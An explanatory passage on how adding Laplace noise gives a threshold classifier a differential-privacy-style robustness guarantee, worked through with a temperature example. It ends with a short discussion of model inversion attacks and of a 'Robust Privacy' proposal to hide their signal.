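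For example, suppose a classifier answers 1 for temperatures of at least 18.3 degrees. Adding Laplace noise of scale 0.2 to the temperature gives differential privacy with ε = 0.5 for changes of up to 0.1 degrees. The guarantee then requires the more likely label to be more than e, or about 2.7, times as likely as the other. At 18.6 degrees, the noisy classifier answers 1 with probability 89% and 0 with probability 11%, so no change of up to 0.1 degrees can alter the final answer. At 18.35 degrees, the probabilities are 61% and 39%, which is too close for the guarantee to apply. No guarantee is possible at this temperature, because a change of 0.1 degrees can move it across the threshold.

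This kind of guarantee can also make some attacks on training data harder. In *model inversion*, an attacker tries to reconstruct typical training inputs, such as recognisable faces, by making small changes to an input and observing how the model's output changes. *Robust Privacy* (2026) proposes to hide this signal by keeping the prediction constant around each input. This does not make the training algorithm differentially private, because the predicted labels of inputs that are far apart can still reveal whether a particular record was in the training data.
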